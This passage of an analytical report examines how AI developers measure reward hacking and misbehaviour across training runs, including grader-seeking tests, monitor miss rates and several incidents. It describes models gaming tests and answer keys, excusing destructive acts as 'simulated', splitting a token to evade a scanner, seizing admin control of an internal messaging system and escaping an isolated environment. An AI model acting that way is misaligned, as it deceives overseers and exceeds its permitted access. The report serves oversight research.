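| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Some flagged episodes are not exploits. In 42% of Mythos 5's flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check for a violation, and in about 16% it guessed what was in the answer key. In another 19%, it invented an excuse to give up. If these proportions were the same late in training, episodes with the argument about tests alone made up about 0.8% of all episodes at that stage.

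The table gives no onset date because the behaviour was already present at the first measurement in every run. It must have begun either early in reinforcement learning or before it. Measuring the starting model and the first few checkpoints would show which is right.

Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret. If a company repairs or removes flawed environments during a run, the rate can fall even though the model would behave just as badly in the old ones. Anthropic reports that the mix of environments differed between models, so comparisons of their rates are unreliable too. Running every checkpoint on the same set of tasks would avoid both problems.

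Anthropic did use fixed scenarios for two of the models, and the results differed from those in the training episodes. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, Opus 5's average score for biased reasoning in the scenarios fell from about 4.4 early in training to 1.7 late in training, but the share of training episodes flagged was 2.7% at both times. The scenarios were designed to provoke severe cases, while the training episodes contained milder ones, so neither measure can replace the other.

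An average over a whole run can also hide a concentrated problem. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by reasoning that it was in a simulation. These cases came mostly from a small group of computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution. In the related task families, the rate fell from about 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a reviewer would have to read about 12,000 randomly chosen episodes from the whole run, but only about 460 early episodes from those families. Sampling separately from each type of task would find such behaviour much sooner.

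### A planned measurement on o3 checkpoints

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a measurement that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, designed in advance. It tests whether a model does what it thinks its grader rewards, even when its user or developer wants something else. The study used checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

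The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one version, the grader rewards a particular style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. In the other version, the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is

(share of answers in the style when the grader prefers it) − (share when the leadership prefers it).

If a model uses the style in 80% of answers in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both preferences would have a gap near zero, and one that follows the leadership would have a negative gap.

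The gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while similar comparisons without a grader stayed closer to zero. In tests of honesty, the late checkpoint's behaviour also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The method passed a check on an open model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to exploit rewards. That model had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

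This is some of the best evidence of a trend within a large training run, because the researchers applied the same planned test to successive checkpoints. But it does not show when an exploit emerged. A model that follows its grader may have no flaw to exploit, and, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can exploit a flaw out of habit without thinking about a grader. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. Neither that figure nor the grader gap measures how often a model exploits flaws.

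### Problems that OpenAI discovered later

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures in a model trained to work on its own for long periods. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them together later.

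OpenAI discovered these failures, which its existing tests had missed, while employees were using the model on a limited, monitored basis. The monitoring was planned, but the company had not been looking for these particular behaviours and did not identify when in training they emerged. It also did not publish how often they occurred. It later replayed some of the situations to test new safeguards. Replaying the same situations with earlier checkpoints would help show when the model acquired the behaviour.

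Rogero describes a longer delay, drawing on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. For more than two months, OpenAI's models used an internal software system to exchange messages, and they eventually gained administrator control of it. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' access and continued training, but days later the models found a new way to communicate through the same system.

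This account gives a minimum duration for the behaviour and makes clear that it was discovered by accident. It does not establish how much reward the models gained by using the system, so some of the behaviour may not count as an exploit in the sense used here. Still, it shows that a behaviour can persist for months in a major developer's systems before anyone notices.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main reinforcement-learning runs, and had not monitored every training run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools in models at least as capable as its model Sol. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as generating the monitored activity.

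### Faster alerts during training

In September, a model used a configuration error to reach the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's new system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, while the run was still going, and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

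Fifteen minutes is the delay between an action and an alert. It does not show how long the model had been prone to such actions, since earlier episodes may have contained failed attempts. OpenAI gives neither the share of episodes that attempted the breach nor a forecast of when such attempts would have become common, so readers can't tell how far ahead of that point the alert came. The exploit rate matters less for a dangerous action, because a single episode may justify stopping the run, but operators also need to know the rate when a flaw in grading slowly distorts training.

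OpenAI proposed wider changes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its guidelines include cleaning up training tasks, avoiding rewards for exploits, and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also include storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

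These recommendations are for future runs and contain no evidence about when past exploits emerged. But permanent transcripts of a whole run could provide much better evidence, because developers could search them for an exploit they had only just recognised.

### Missed cases and outside checks

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a four-layer monitoring system whose first layer uses probes of the model's activations. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5% of the activity that passes these probes still goes to the next layer, which helps find cases the probes missed.

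A random sample like this can also help estimate how many cases the probes missed. If further review finds 3 real cases in the 5% sample, the best estimate is 60 across everything the probes let through, with a 95% range of about 12 to 175. In frontier reinforcement-learning runs, however, a language model reviews the agent's reasoning and actions without the probes filtering them first, so the 5% sample can't be used to estimate what that reviewer misses during training.

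According to Anthropic's assessment, one of the company's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, which included the claim that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The incident took place outside training, but a monitor that a model's reasoning can mislead would also undercount exploits in a training log.

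OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that during training it evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If OpenAI published those results for each checkpoint, along with the number of flagged episodes, outsiders could correct the counts for missed cases.

So far, the developers have carried out most of the checks themselves. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors and reported that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent validation of that test. Anthropic has given METR, which evaluates AI models, at least eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. METR's investigation could check Anthropic's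 explanation of the incidents, but estimating the exploit rate of a production run independently would require a random sample of that run's training episodes.
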